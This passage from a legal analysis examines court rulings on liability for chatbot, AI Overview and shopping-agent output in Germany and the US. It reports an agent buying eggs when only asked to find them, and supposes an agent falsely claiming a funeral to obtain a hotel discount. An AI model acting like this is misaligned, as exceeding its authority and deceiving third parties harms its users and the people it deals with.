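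The comparison is weaker than the judges suggested. The contract generator could use only clauses that somebody had written, but nobody had written that Dr. Rick was a specialist. The judges' argument about Aesthetify's control of the chatbot does not depend on the comparison. Aesthetify ran the chatbot and could tell it how to answer, and the judges saw proof of this in how easily the company had stopped the false replies. It did not matter that nobody can trace how the model arrives at a particular answer.

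Aesthetify also cited German cases on businesses that give others an opportunity to break the law, such as online marketplaces. Under these cases, a marketplace operator is liable for a seller's misleading advertising only if it failed to take reasonable steps against it. The judges held that the cases did not apply because the chatbot was not a third party, so Aesthetify had committed the violation itself. In Eckert's *Liability for AI* (2026), the lawyer Marian Klingebiel describes the chatbot as part of the company's "business organization" and concludes that even accurate training data does not protect a company.

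The judges added that Aesthetify would have lost even under the marketplace cases. People considering a cosmetic procedure obviously want to know whether the doctor is a specialist, and Aesthetify knew this because it advertised the titles of the specialists it employed. A careful company would therefore have expected the question and realized that the chatbot might hallucinate an answer. Aesthetify later stopped the false replies easily, so the judges thought it could reasonably have prevented them before launch. This account of carelessness is more thorough than the one in *Moffatt*, although the German result did not depend on it.

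Aesthetify's last argument was that customers know AI makes mistakes and would also look at the doctors' profiles on the website, which were correct. The judges knew of no general experience to support this. They wrote that many consumers place particular trust in a computer's answer because they think machines make fewer mistakes than people. They cited no survey for that, and it may become less true as people get used to chatbots. The judges argued more convincingly that Aesthetify would hardly have installed a chatbot to communicate with customers if it had expected them to distrust it. By that reasoning, telling customers that they are talking to an AI, which Klingebiel says EU law requires from August 2, 2026, would not have relieved the company of responsibility.

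The judges left open whether a company is also responsible when a user provokes a false answer with a slanted question. They considered all three questions neutral. That is debatable for the question about which title the two men held, since it assumes they held one. But the question of whether they were specialists assumes nothing and also produced a false title.

A German copyright ruling points to a possible answer. According to a headnote in Bavaria's online legal database (Gesetze Bayern, 2025), the operators of a language model are liable for infringing output because they control it, but they can lose that control to a user who provokes the output with more than simple prompts. The case has gone on appeal to the Higher Regional Court of Munich. If judges applied this reasoning to false statements, a company would have a good defense against someone like the man who instructed a Chevrolet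 dealer's chatbot to agree with everything he said.

The Hamm judgment could also change on appeal. Klingebiel reports that the judges gave permission to appeal to the Bundesgerichtshof because the questions about attribution were important. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the judgment as not final as of June 2026. DLA Piper wrote that month that the case "remains on appeal," but permission to appeal does not show that Aesthetify appealed, and the Bundesgerichtshof does not appear to have ruled.

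### Compensation or an order to stop

In both cases the chatbot's words counted as the company's own, but the claimants had to prove different things. Moffatt had to show that the company had been careless, and that he had reasonably relied on what the chatbot said and suffered a loss as a result. The association had to show only that Aesthetify had made a misleading statement that could influence a customer's decision. It did not have to prove that any patient had believed the chatbot or that the company was at fault. It received no compensation beyond the €260 for its letter.

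| | *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | Aesthetify judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant | The customer | A consumer association |
| Legal basis | Negligent misrepresentation | Unfair Competition Act |
| Proof of fault | Required | Not required |
| Proof of reliance and loss | Required | Not required |
| Result | C$812.02 for the customer | Order to stop, and €260 for the warning letter |

An order to stop doesn't get a customer's money back, and many customers lose too little to sue. Bilanz's *Hilfe, falsche Info vom Chatbot! Wer jetzt haftet* (2026) describes a Swiss father who asked the chatbot of GoMo, a mobile phone company, about roaming charges before his daughter went to France. It replied that her plan included up to three gigabytes of data. She used much less but received a bill for 44 francs, because the chatbot had mixed up two pieces of information. GoMo offered to cancel the bill only if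 she switched to a plan that cost five francs more. Its parent company, Salt, refunded the money after a consumer program on Swiss radio and television took up the case.

Few people would go to court over 44 francs, and Moffatt's tribunal fees alone were C$125. An association that can sue without having lost anything itself can deal with such errors before they affect many more customers. Eckert expects Swiss courts to reach a conclusion similar to the Hamm judges' by applying Switzerland's own unfair competition law.

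A company facing a German claim of this kind cannot end it just by correcting the chatbot. German courts presume that a business that has made a misleading statement may repeat it, and usually only an undertaking backed by a penalty removes that presumption. Aesthetify refused to sign one, so it lost a case about statements its chatbot had been unable to make for a year. It may have had good reason to refuse, since a company that cannot predict what its chatbot will say takes a risk when it promises never to repeat a claim. But the court order exposes it to much the same risk. If the chatbot gives the directors another misleading title, the court can fine Aesthetify only if it was at fault, so the quality of its filter would matter.

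DLA Piper sees the two cases as early signs that courts are "effectively holding companies strictly liable" for what chatbots state on their websites. That fairly describes the German order but slightly overstates *Moffatt*, where Rivers found the airline careless, although almost any wrong answer would fail the test as he applied it. As of June 2026, DLA Piper knew of no similar decision in the United States. It notes that state legislatures could remove the third-party defense themselves, as California has largely done.

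The German judgment also does not settle whether a chatbot's promise would bind its deployer under a contract, because the Hamm judges applied only unfair competition law. In the eBay cases, an account holder's carelessness could make them liable for infringements but did not bind them to a contract. Klingebiel thinks that a chatbot's false statements about products, prices or delivery can also create contractual obligations.

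### Repair as evidence of control

Aesthetify fixed its chatbot within two weeks of the warning letter, and the judges cited the fix as proof that the company controlled the chatbot and could have prevented the false replies before launch. This seems to punish the company for doing the right thing. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a client to leave a faulty chatbot alone until the dispute is over.

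Under Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, if someone takes a measure that would have made an earlier harm less likely, the other side may not use it to prove negligence, other culpable conduct, a defect or the need for a warning. For example, if a customer falls on a broken step at Oak & Son and the owner repairs it the next day, the customer cannot use the repair to show that the owner had been careless. The rule is meant to encourage people to make things safer, and it also reflects that careful people repair things too.

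But the rule allows a judge to admit evidence of a repair to prove that the defendant had control, or that a precaution was feasible, if the defendant disputes the point. Aesthetify disputed control by arguing that the chatbot worked autonomously. An American judge could therefore have admitted the prompt change and the filter for the main purpose the Hamm judges used them for.

The judges' other use of the repair would be harder to justify in an American court. Aesthetify had argued that it had no reason to expect the problem, not that a filter was impossible before launch, and a repair made after a complaint doesn't show what the company should have expected before it. Blocking the word "Facharzt" is easy once somebody has pointed out that the chatbot misuses it, but before launch Aesthetify would have had to pick that word from all the things a chatbot might get wrong. The fact that patients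 were bound to ask about qualifications was better evidence, and it didn't depend on the repair.

In *Moffatt*, Rivers mentioned an email in which an Air Canada employee promised to have the chatbot updated, but he did not treat the planned update as evidence of carelessness or control.

The German reasoning probably will not discourage many repairs. A deployer that leaves a false answer online risks further violations, and an American deployer that knows of a false promise and does nothing risks estoppel or ratification. Refusing to repair the chatbot would also do little to hide the deployer's control, because almost any business can switch its chatbot off, as Aesthetify did as soon as the letter arrived.

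The judgment could, however, give companies a reason to have less control over their chatbots. Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* reads it to mean that a reply counts as the deployer's own conduct as long as the deployer can sufficiently influence how the AI operates. A shop that rents a chatbot whose instructions only the supplier can change might argue that it has no such influence. It would probably lose, because the Hamm judges also stressed that the operator sets the system in motion, and the shop chose to put the chatbot on its website. But the judges did not have to decide whether that choice is enough by itself, because Aesthetify was able to get the chatbot's instructions changed.

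## False statements from a developer's own assistant

Aesthetify could blame the contractor that had built its chatbot, but when a developer offers its own assistant, the same company has trained the model, written the instructions and published the answer. Often the injured person has never used the assistant and discovers that it has told other people something false about them. Nobody promised this person anything, and they did not rely on the statement, so contract law and negligent misrepresentation don't help them, and they sue for harm to their reputation instead.

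In the United States, the usual claim is defamation, which covers false statements made to others that harm the claimant's reputation. German courts protect much the same interest through the right of personality, which they extend to companies and associations.

### Grok's claim about Campact

Campact is a German association that sees itself as a platform for political campaigns, according to heise's *LG Hamburg*. On August 6, 2025, Grok replied in German to a user on X with a list of organizations it described as heavily dependent on state funding. Grok wrote that a high share of Campact's money came from the federal government, and it cited a national news program and parliamentary reports as its sources. Campact denied receiving any public money, directly or indirectly, and asked the regional court in Hamburg for an injunction against xAI.

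LG Hamburg (2025) granted the injunction on September 23 without a hearing, in case 324 O 461/25. Because the claim damaged Campact's reputation in that context, xAI had to support it. The company had a chance to respond but offered nothing on this point, so the judges treated the claim as untrue.

They gave two reasons for holding xAI responsible. xAI operated the @grok account and had to answer for what the AI posted there. It had also, "in any event," made the statements its own by presenting them on the account.

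The second reason comes from German law on publishing other people's words. Readers would take a newspaper's editorial as the paper's own view, but not the same text printed as a reader's letter. The Bundesgerichtshof asks whether a reasonable average user would see that the operator had taken responsibility for the content. Munich's regional court later quoted this test in a case about Google (LG München I, 2026). Judges are supposed to be cautious about finding that an operator has taken responsibility.

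The doctrine of adoption fits Grok awkwardly, because there was no other author whose words xAI could adopt. But it has an advantage for claimants over ratification, because it depends on how the post looks to readers rather than on what the company knew. It therefore did not matter whether anyone at xAI had seen the reply before Campact complained.

The judges saw no reason to think X users would discount a post because an AI had written it. Grok's posts described its statements as fact-based, so the judges expected users to give them extra weight. Grok's claim about its accuracy therefore counted against xAI, much as a chatbot's claim about its authority would count against a shop under the instrument theory.

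xAI faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The post was still online when the judges ruled, almost seven weeks after it appeared.

The order is a weak precedent because it is provisional and only three pages long, and because xAI never defended the truth of the claim. Neither side appears to have obtained a later judgment. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI*, a law firm's summary, lists the case's status as unknown, and OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims*, an AI-generated database entry from March 2026, describes only this ruling.

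### Why Google's summaries were its own content

Google shows an AI Overview, a generated summary with links, above the results of many searches. On January 20, 2026, somebody searched Google for the Munich publisher Verlagshaus24 and the German word for "scam", which autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview began with "Yes" and stated that the publisher was known for dubious business practices. It connected the publisher with unrelated companies, listed the features of the supposed scam and advised readers what to do. A second search six days later produced a similar overview. In both overviews, the first source cited was a law firm's article that did not mention the publisher.

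The publisher and a subsidiary complained to Google by letter and email on February 2. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred the companies to an online form, which they used. A search on February 10 still produced much the same text. On February 24 Google asked for more information.

On May 28, in case 26 O 869/26, the Munich judges prohibited Google from repeating most of the statements. They held that the overviews were Google's own content, not a display of search results. An ordinary results page shows links and short extracts, while the overviews gave newly worded answers under headings found in none of the sources. Most importantly, they contained statements that were in none of the sources, including the connection with the other companies and a claim that the publisher often changed its name. The judges attributed the statements to Google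 because it had introduced the AI and only it could influence the AI's algorithms.

A company's duties depend on this classification. German law normally treats a search engine as an indirect interferer, meaning someone who contributes to harm caused by another person. It has to act only after learning of an obvious violation. The Munich judges treated Google as a direct interferer, whose own conduct causes the harm. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sums up their view of the overviews as "authorship rather than retrieval."

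The judges held Google responsible for the overview as its own statement, but they did not give it an author's full freedom of speech. They classified the remark about dubious practices as an opinion, and German law strongly protects even unfounded opinions. They gave this one little weight because it rested on a false connection with other companies, and because it was the output of an algorithm and expressed nobody's conviction. It is consistent to hold Google responsible for the overview while hardly treating it as Google's own opinion, since a company can be responsible for words that nobody there believes. However, this leaves a generated opinion with less protection than a columnist's.

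Google won on two points. First, the claim that the publisher worked with a debt collector was not damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google, so the publisher had to show that the claim was false, and it had not. Second, another sentence that the publisher wanted banned appeared in neither overview.

### Why search and hosting protections failed

Google argued that it was only passing on other people's information. UTS (2026) explains that a search platform acting as a passive conduit is liable only if it fails to act after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. Google relied mainly on two rulings by the Bundesgerichtshof.

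In a 2018 ruling, that court had refused to make search engines check pages before listing them. It reasoned that nobody could use the internet without search engines, and that their operators cannot investigate what a page says because they have no contact with whoever wrote it. The Munich judges accepted this but thought neither reason applied to AI Overviews. Links already make the internet usable without a summary, and Google can check its summary against the source pages without contacting anybody.

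In its 2013 ruling on autocomplete, the Bundesgerichtshof held that Google was responsible in principle for its suggested search terms, but normally had to act only once it knew of a possible violation. The Munich judges distinguished overviews from these suggestions because an overview answers a question rather than proposing one.

Google's other defence was the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. Article 6 protects a company that stores information its users supply, as long as the company does not know the information is illegal or removes it promptly once it finds out. The judges held that Google was not acting only as a host. Article 6 would protect X on the same conditions if a user posted about Campact, but Grok's reply came from an account that xAI itself ran.

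The judges also considered what would happen if they ruled the other way. The publisher could not sue the websites the overview cited, because they had never made the false statements. If Google had to remove only obvious violations, a victim whose case needed closer examination would have nobody to sue. This is a good argument for making Google check complaints properly, but a weaker one for making it liable before anyone has complained.

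The ruling leaves room for that distinction. The judges considered whether Google's duty to check an overview begins only when someone complains, but they did not have to decide, because the publisher had complained through two channels and Google had not compared the text with its sources. A later court could therefore limit the ruling to companies that ignore a complaint, although the judges' main reasoning does not depend on there having been one.

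### Links, warnings and hurried readers

Google also argued that users can check the links and know that they should not blindly trust an AI. The judges answered with a rule from press law. A newspaper is responsible for a front-page headline that makes a complete statement, even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the front page. An AI Overview likewise makes sense on its own, and the ones in this case contained no hint that they might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if users had to check every link.

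That last point resembles the Hamm court's remark that a company would hardly install a chatbot it expected customers to distrust. It is persuasive against a company that advertises quick answers. But the judges did not have to decide how a prominent warning inside the overview would affect liability. The rule about headlines suggests that a general notice such as "AI can make mistakes" would not be enough, since a newspaper could not protect itself by printing "headlines may be wrong" on its front page. A specific warning, such as one that the cited article does not mention the publisher, might protect the company better, but a system able to give that warning could leave the claim out.

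Google told the court that its system no longer produced the disputed texts. The judges still saw a risk of repetition because Google had not signed an undertaking backed by a penalty and could not rule out that its algorithms would generate the statements again. They also declined to limit the order to Germany.

PPC Land, a marketing news site, notes that the judgment is provisional and open to appeal. MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reported on June 15 that Google was challenging it. There appears to be no appeal decision yet.

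### The Berlin perfume case

Four days after the Munich judgment, LG Berlin II (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about the same feature. In case 52 O 62/26 eV, a perfume company sought an order against the use of its trademarks in AI Overviews and in Google's AI Mode, where users put questions directly to the AI. When users asked for "scent twins" of the company's perfumes, the generated texts named cheaper imitations and linked to their sellers. The court refused the order on June 1.

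They held that Google neither presented the texts as its own content nor adopted them. In their view, an ordinary attentive user understands that the AI summarizes search results and does not expect Google to create anything. They also found that Google did not determine what the texts said, because that depended entirely on which information from other websites matched the question.

The law explains part of the difference. A company infringes an EU trademark only if it uses the mark in its own commercial communication and controls that use, and Google was not selling perfume. The perfume company had also made clear that its case was not about Google's failure to act after a complaint. Its unfair competition claim failed because a search engine and a perfume seller do not compete.

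The facts also differed, since the AI in the Munich case had invented a connection between companies, while nothing in the Berlin judgment suggests that the AI had invented the imitations. One could reconcile the rulings by treating a faithful summary as a search result and an invention as the company's own statement. The law firm SKW Schwarz reads both rulings as applying the same principle, that a provider loses the protections of a neutral intermediary if people understand the output as the provider's own statement.

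That reconciliation doesn't resolve all of the conflict. The Munich judges relied partly on the overview's own wording and structure, which a faithful summary also has. They also thought Google controlled the output through its algorithms, but the Berlin judges disagreed. On this point the Berlin reasoning is too broad, since a sentence that appears on no website cannot depend entirely on the content of websites.

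Vetrugno writes that the Munich, Hamburg, Hamm and Frankfurt rulings are converging. According to PPC Land, the Frankfurt court accepted in September 2025 that a false AI Overview could be unlawful, but dismissed the claim because the summary was not false. Vetrugno does not discuss the Berlin case, so "convergence" is too strong. The Bundesgerichtshof cannot settle the disagreement through these two cases as they stand, because German interim proceedings end at the higher regional courts. It would need a case that has gone through full proceedings, such as the one from Hamm.

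### Walters v. OpenAI

The developer won the first American decision on the merits. In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of a website about guns, used ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit that a gun-rights group, the Second Amendment Foundation, had brought against Washington State's attorney general. He pasted in passages from the complaint and received accurate summaries. When he then gave ChatGPT a link to the complaint, it replied that it could not open links, but it produced a summary when he tried again. According to this summary, the lawsuit accused Mark Walters of embezzling the foundation's money.

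Walters, a radio host, had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Riehl doubted the accusation, found within about an hour and a half that it was false, and did not publish it. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County ruled for the company without a trial. She gave several grounds, each sufficient for the ruling.

Under Georgia law, a statement is defamatory only if a reasonable reader would take it as describing actual facts. Cason considered what a reader in Riehl's position would have understood. ChatGPT had just displayed a message that it could not open the link. OpenAI had warned in its terms and in a notice on the screen that the answers might be wrong, and Riehl had seen ChatGPT make things up before. He also had the real complaint, and in the end he did not believe the summary. The disclaimers helped OpenAI,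 but they were only some of the reasons he had to doubt it.

The claimant also has to prove fault. For a private person this means at least negligence, a failure to take the care a reasonable publisher would. Walters argued that a careful company would not release a system that invents false statements about people. Cason rejected this argument because it would make OpenAI liable merely for operating ChatGPT, however careful the company had been. OpenAI had presented evidence of its efforts to reduce errors and warn users, and Walters had not shown what a reasonable company would have done differently.

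Cason held that Walters was in any case a public figure, who must prove "actual malice" under the Supreme Court's *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). Actual malice means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Nobody at OpenAI knew about the summary, and knowing that ChatGPT makes mistakes in general did not amount to knowing about this one.

Finally, Walters conceded that he had suffered no loss. He also had not asked for a correction before suing, which Georgia law requires for punitive damages.

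The ruling on fault is the most likely to help other developers, because it applies however many people read the statement. Cason's ruling on meaning depends much more on Riehl's circumstances, and may not apply to a reader who asks a simple question, gets a confident answer and has no document to compare it with. Her decision also comes from a single trial judge and does not bind courts elsewhere.

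Google has since made the disclaimer argument for AI Overviews, telling a federal judge in an Illinois case that ordinary users would not take the overviews as fact because of the disclaimers that come with them, as the legal news service Mealey's reported in *Google* (2026). Mealey's *Parties Brief Court On AI Overview Murder Defamation Case Issues* (2025) reports that the claimant, in what appears to be the same case, complains that an overview described him as a convicted drug offender serving a life sentence for several murders. The Munich judges rejected much the same argument about disclaimers. The argument is harder to make for an overview than for a ChatGPT conversation like Riehl's, because the overview appears above ordinary search results and its reader may never have chosen to consult an AI.

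### After a complaint

Walters never told OpenAI about the error before he sued, but the conservative activist Robby Starbuck says he told Google repeatedly. According to his complaint, which Judge Adams (2026) recounts in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, he learned in December 2023 that Google's chatbot Bard was falsely linking him to a white supremacist. On December 13 he posted about it on X, tagging Google's chief executive, and a Google employee contacted him that day. The following February, she wrote to him that she had tried to help but failed, and that she had resigned.

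Starbuck sent two letters to Google's legal department in July and August 2025. His lawsuit concerns 22 statements from the weeks after the second letter, including false claims that women had accused him of sexual assault and that he had shot a man in the leg. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that he also sued Meta over its chatbot but later dropped that case.

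On July 24, 2026, Adams refused to dismiss the case. At this stage a Delaware judge assumes that the complaint's factual allegations are true and decides only whether the claimant could conceivably win, so Adams made no findings about Google's conduct. Google had argued that Starbuck did not adequately allege damages, publication to other people or actual malice. For the purposes of its motion, it did not dispute that an AI's output can be defamatory.

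The complaints could make actual malice easier to prove than it was for Walters. Once a company's staff have read that a particular accusation is false, any repetition of it is a known error. But Adams had not seen the letters and did not know which statements they identified. Google could have been warned that Bard was wrong about a white supremacist and still not have known that its AI would later invent a shooting.

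Some of Starbuck's evidence also comes from the system he is suing over. He alleges that Google's AI admitted giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and admitted a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Before the parties had exchanged evidence, Adams would not rule out that the AI could examine its own programming. That is procedurally defensible, but the admissions are poor evidence. A model can produce a precise figure without access to any record of its users, which is also why Grok was an unreliable source on xAI. Google's logs would be far better evidence of how many people saw the statements.

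Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has a stronger case than Walters had. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* describes an AI Overview stating that the state's attorney general had sued solar lenders, "including Wolf River Electric," over hidden fees. The attorney general had not sued Wolf River. Google's autocomplete also suggested searches for a Wolf River lawsuit and settlement. The company claims large losses, and potential customers who search for a firm before hiring it are more likely than Riehl to believe what they read. If the judge treats Wolf River as a private company, it may have to prove only negligence.

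No court appears to have ruled yet on the defamation claim itself. The case began in a state court in Ramsey County with Wolf River Electric's summons and complaint, *Wolf River Google AI Lawsuit* (2025). A letter served with these papers on March 14, 2025, put the company's 2024 losses at $24.7 million, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog. Google tried to move the case to federal court, but in January 2026 the federal judge Jeffrey Bryan held that it had asked too late, because the letter had already shown Google that enough money was at stake for a federal court. The case therefore went back to the state court, according to Mealey's *Google's Removal Of AI Defamation Case Untimely, Judge Says* (2026).

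A German claimant who wants only an order to stop has an easier task, because the Munich judges did not require proof of fault. German law generally requires at least negligence for damages, which the publisher in the Munich case did not seek.

### Section 230

American law protects platforms from liability for what their users post more strongly than European law does. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal statute, shields companies from liability for comments, pictures, videos and ads on their platforms, according to Bloomberg Law's *California's TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026). Unlike the European rule, it generally still protects a company that does nothing after receiving a complaint.

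The protection covers information "provided by another information content provider." The statute defines such a provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part," for creating or developing the information. If a user posts on X that Campact lives on taxpayers' money, the user is the provider and X is protected. But if Grok posts the same sentence, xAI's system wrote it, and it is hard to identify anyone else who provided it.

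A developer could answer that its model only recombines what other people have written. This defense is most plausible when an assistant accurately quotes a web page that is wrong, and least plausible when the assistant invents something no one else wrote, such as the lawsuit against Wolf River. If a user supplies the falsehood, for example by pasting in an accusation and asking for better grammar, the developer can fairly argue that the user is the provider. The Munich judges, applying a different statute, also gave most weight to whether the statement existed anywhere outside the summary.

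Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated text because such text goes beyond selecting or digesting other people's content. His remark was not a ruling. The courts did not base their decisions in *Walters* or Starbuck's case on Section 230, and no appellate court appears to have decided whether it covers an assistant's answers. Google did not raise Section 230 when it argued for dismissing Starbuck's case, though this does not mean that Google accepts the defense would fail.

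### When the assistant writes as its owner

Suppose Nora Hale owns a developer called Larkspur. Larkspur's assistant posts on its public account, "I fired Daniel Reed for stealing from us. Nora." In fact, Reed resigned to take another job, and Hale did not write the post. Reed can complain that he was falsely accused, and Hale can complain that the accusation was attributed to her.

Reed's claim is ordinary defamation. Larkspur is responsible under the Hamburg reasoning because it runs the account, whoever the "I" in the post is supposed to be. Writing in the first person probably makes Larkspur's position worse. A notice that AI can make mistakes is of little use to a reader who thinks a human wrote the post, and that reader would expect Hale to know whom she had fired. If describing Grok's posts as fact-based gave them extra weight, an apparent claim of first-hand knowledge should too.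 Larkspur's best reply is that the account carries the assistant's name, so a reasonable reader would have noticed that something was wrong. That reply is weaker if Hale sometimes uses the account herself.

Owning the company does not by itself make Hale the speaker. In an American court, Reed would need to show that she took part, for instance by ordering the post or repeating it on her own account. German law may reach further. The Munich judges described an indirect interferer as someone who deliberately contributes to a violation, which can include exploiting another person's act despite having the legal power to prevent it. If Hale learned of the post, could have had it deleted and left it up because it suited her, Reed could argue that she is personally responsible. This would be a new use of the rule, because the act came from a program rather than another person.

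Hale's own complaint is that the assistant attributed to her a statement she never made. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the US Supreme Court explained that an invented quotation can harm the supposed speaker in two ways. It may attribute a false factual claim to them, or the mere fact of having said it may make them look bad. Hale now looks like an employer who publicly accuses former staff of theft. In 1973, Germany's Constitutional Court upheld an award of 15,000 marks to Princess Soraya, the former wife of the Shah of Iran, after a magazine printed an invented interview with her.

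However, people who consent to a publication cannot normally sue over it, so Hale would lose if she had approved a persona that answers in her name. In the United States, as a public figure, she would also have to prove that somebody at her own company knew the post was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

The same tests apply to Grok's reply about Epstein, which was written as if by Musk. If Musk had earlier said much the same thing himself, the content would be accurate and only the attribution of this post would be false. An American defamation claim would then probably fail, because a substantially true statement is not defamatory. The reply also mentioned an ex-wife, who could have her own claim if what it said about her was false and damaging. Grok later called the screenshot fake, which could have defamed someone who shared it if Grok had identified that person as the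 forger.

The orders a court could make depend heavily on the country. A German judge could, within weeks, prohibit Larkspur from repeating the accusation against Reed, with a fine for each culpable breach, and could later order a correction. Because of the First Amendment, American judges rarely prohibit speech before a trial, but many will afterwards forbid a defendant to repeat the specific statement the court has found defamatory. Until then, Reed's main prospect is damages, and his best first step is a written complaint that quotes the post exactly, so that Larkspur cannot later claim it did not know.

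Hale may want a broader order that bars the assistant from ever writing as her. The Hamburg and Munich orders are a poor model for this because each prohibits particular statements in the form in which they appeared. German courts also extend such orders to statements that are the same in substance, but a new post in Hale's name on a different subject would probably not be covered. Hale does not need a court order, since she can tell Larkspur's engineers to change the system prompt. Someone who does not control the company but whose name the assistant has used in the same way would have to return to court for each new statement or persuade a judge to issue a broader order.

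## AI agents that write and buy in their user's name

Unlike Nora Hale, who never asked Larkspur's assistant to write as her, people who use personal agents ask the agent to write as them. They do so because an agent that answers email or orders groceries is useful only if others treat what it does as coming from its user.

### How the agent gets its user's voice

Suppose Ruth wants an agent to arrange a trip to Lisbon. She first connects it to her mailbox. Her mail provider lists the permissions the software requests, such as reading and sending messages, and when she agrees, it issues a digital key for those tasks. The agent can then send mail from Ruth's address, under her name and with her usual signature. Its messages pass filters for forged senders, because those filters check whether a message came through Ruth's provider, and the agent's messages do. The model can also read her old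 messages and imitate her style.

Many shopping agents work inside a browser. Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, runs on the user's computer and has an optional assistant. According to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, the assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next. If the user is logged in to a shop, the agent uses their account, saved address and card, so the order looks to the shop like an ordinary one from an existing customer.

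The agent therefore speaks as Ruth, much as Ben spoke as the shop owner when he wrote from the owner's email account. Ruth does not object to this, since she set it up, and the law has long allowed an authorized agent to sign with the principal's name. It becomes a problem when the agent does something she did not want.

In the German eBay case, the account holder was not bound by the contract because she did not know her fiancé was using her account and could not have prevented it. Ruth could not make the same argument, because she gave the agent access herself.

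### What Ruth authorized

Suppose Ruth types to her AI agent, "Book a hotel in Lisbon for May 3 to 6, up to $180 a night." She has set a limit of $700 per purchase and switched off the option that asks for her approval before each payment. Commands and settings are evidence of express authority. A room at $175 a night is plainly within that authority, so Ruth owes the hotel for the room just as if she had booked it herself.

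A room at $220 a night is a harder case. The $660 total is within the $700 limit in the settings but breaks the instruction. The instruction should take priority, because the limit covers everything the agent buys and shows little about what Ruth wanted to pay for this hotel.

Under the Restatement, actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believed. A judge applying this test to a program would presumably ask what a competent human assistant would have understood from the same instructions. An assistant told to book a room would expect to accept the hotel's normal check-in rules, but not to enroll Ruth in a loyalty program with an annual fee.

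All this depends on good records, which the agent's supplier usually keeps. *Contracting By Agent* (Patel, 2026) advises companies to keep separate records of the user's instructions, the system's own inferences, the terms on the merchant's page and the terms the agent agreed to. Otherwise, nobody may be able to tell whether a figure of $220 came from Ruth or from the model. Settings can also mislead. *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* (Chen, 2026) reports a dispute over whether Comet's setting for access to browsing history works. A broken setting would still be evidence of what the user wanted, but not of what the agent did.

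FKKS suggests that a habit of letting an agent handle a kind of task can imply permission for it, so past approvals can widen the agent's authority. If the agent went about 20 percent over budget on Ruth's last four trips and she paid each time without comment, she would struggle to call the $220 room unauthorized. Having clicked "Approve" without reading would not help her much, because actual authority depends on what she conveyed, not on what she privately thought. But approving expensive hotels does not imply permission to buy a car, and Ruth can end the pattern at any time by telling the agent to keep to the budget.

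### What the hotel could believe

If Ruth neither instructed nor tolerated the extra spending, the hotel has to rely on how the booking looked. Apparent authority is an awkward fit, because the hotel did not know that anyone but Ruth was involved. A judge could still hold Ruth to the booking by treating the program as her instrument, or by asking, as contract law usually does, what a reasonable hotel would have understood from it.

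Ruth's agent agreed to pay $220 for the room, the same price everyone else pays, so she is very probably bound. She would have a better case if her agent had offered $900, because the hotel should then have suspected a mistake.

She could also protect herself in advance. Suppose her agent's emails end with the line "Sent by Ruth's AI agent, which cannot agree to more than $180 a night." A hotel that has read this cannot reasonably believe that the agent is allowed to agree to $220. The line would somewhat weaken her bargaining position, though, since it reveals her maximum price.

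### Terms, prices and false statements

Customers usually have to accept several pages of terms when they book a hotel room online, and here the agent ticks the box. Ruth gave it permission to book a room, but that does not establish which terms she accepted. Patel points out that the terms of the hotel, the agent and the payment company may all apply at once, and that they can change between the day she gives the instruction and the day the agent carries it out.

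Courts have mostly enforced standard online terms because the customer could have read them. Patel thinks this reasoning is weaker when an agent went through the checkout, because the user never visited the page where the terms appeared. This argument gives Ruth only limited help, since she chose to send a program in her place, and under agency law a principal generally counts as knowing what the agent learned while doing the job. She might escape a clause that no traveler would expect, but probably not an ordinary cancellation fee.

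Users have a stronger case when an agent's purchase starts a subscription. In one of Patel's examples, a household agent buys a replacement product whose terms turn the purchase into a recurring subscription. An instruction to buy one water filter does not authorize a filter every month. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, a 2010 US federal statute, also requires online sellers to obtain a consumer's "express informed consent" before charging for such a subscription. The seller would have to argue that the user gave informed consent through the agent's click, without ever seeing the offer.

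Geoffrey Fowler, a journalist, asked OpenAI's agent to find cheap eggs, not to buy them, but it bought a dozen for $31.43. The purchase was therefore outside the agent's actual authority. However, the seller had no reason to doubt the order, which came from a logged-in customer with a saved card, at a price that included delivery. Fowler's real complaint was against the agent's supplier. The same is true when an agent stays within its budget but buys an item for $450 when an identical one is available for $425.

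Different rules apply when an agent makes a false statement. Suppose Ruth's agent, trying to lower the price, falsely tells the hotel that she is traveling to a funeral, and the hotel takes $40 a night off. American contract law generally lets a party cancel a deal if a material false statement persuaded it to agree, even if the person who benefits did not know the statement was false, so the hotel could cancel. To recover damages for negligent misrepresentation, the hotel would have to show that Ruth was careless, for example because she let the agent negotiate for her without reading its messages. Fraud requires knowledge or recklessness, and she had neither at the time. If she later finds the message in her sent mail and keeps the discount, she may have ratified the deal, including the false statement.

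### Undoing an error under UETA § 10

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act gives individuals a limited right to escape a mistaken order. The drafters had slips of the finger in mind. If Ruth types 11 towels instead of 1 on a shop's website, she can avoid the order under § 10 if she meets four conditions:

- The shop's program gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct the error.
- Once she learns of the error, she promptly tells the shop about it and says that she did not intend to be bound.
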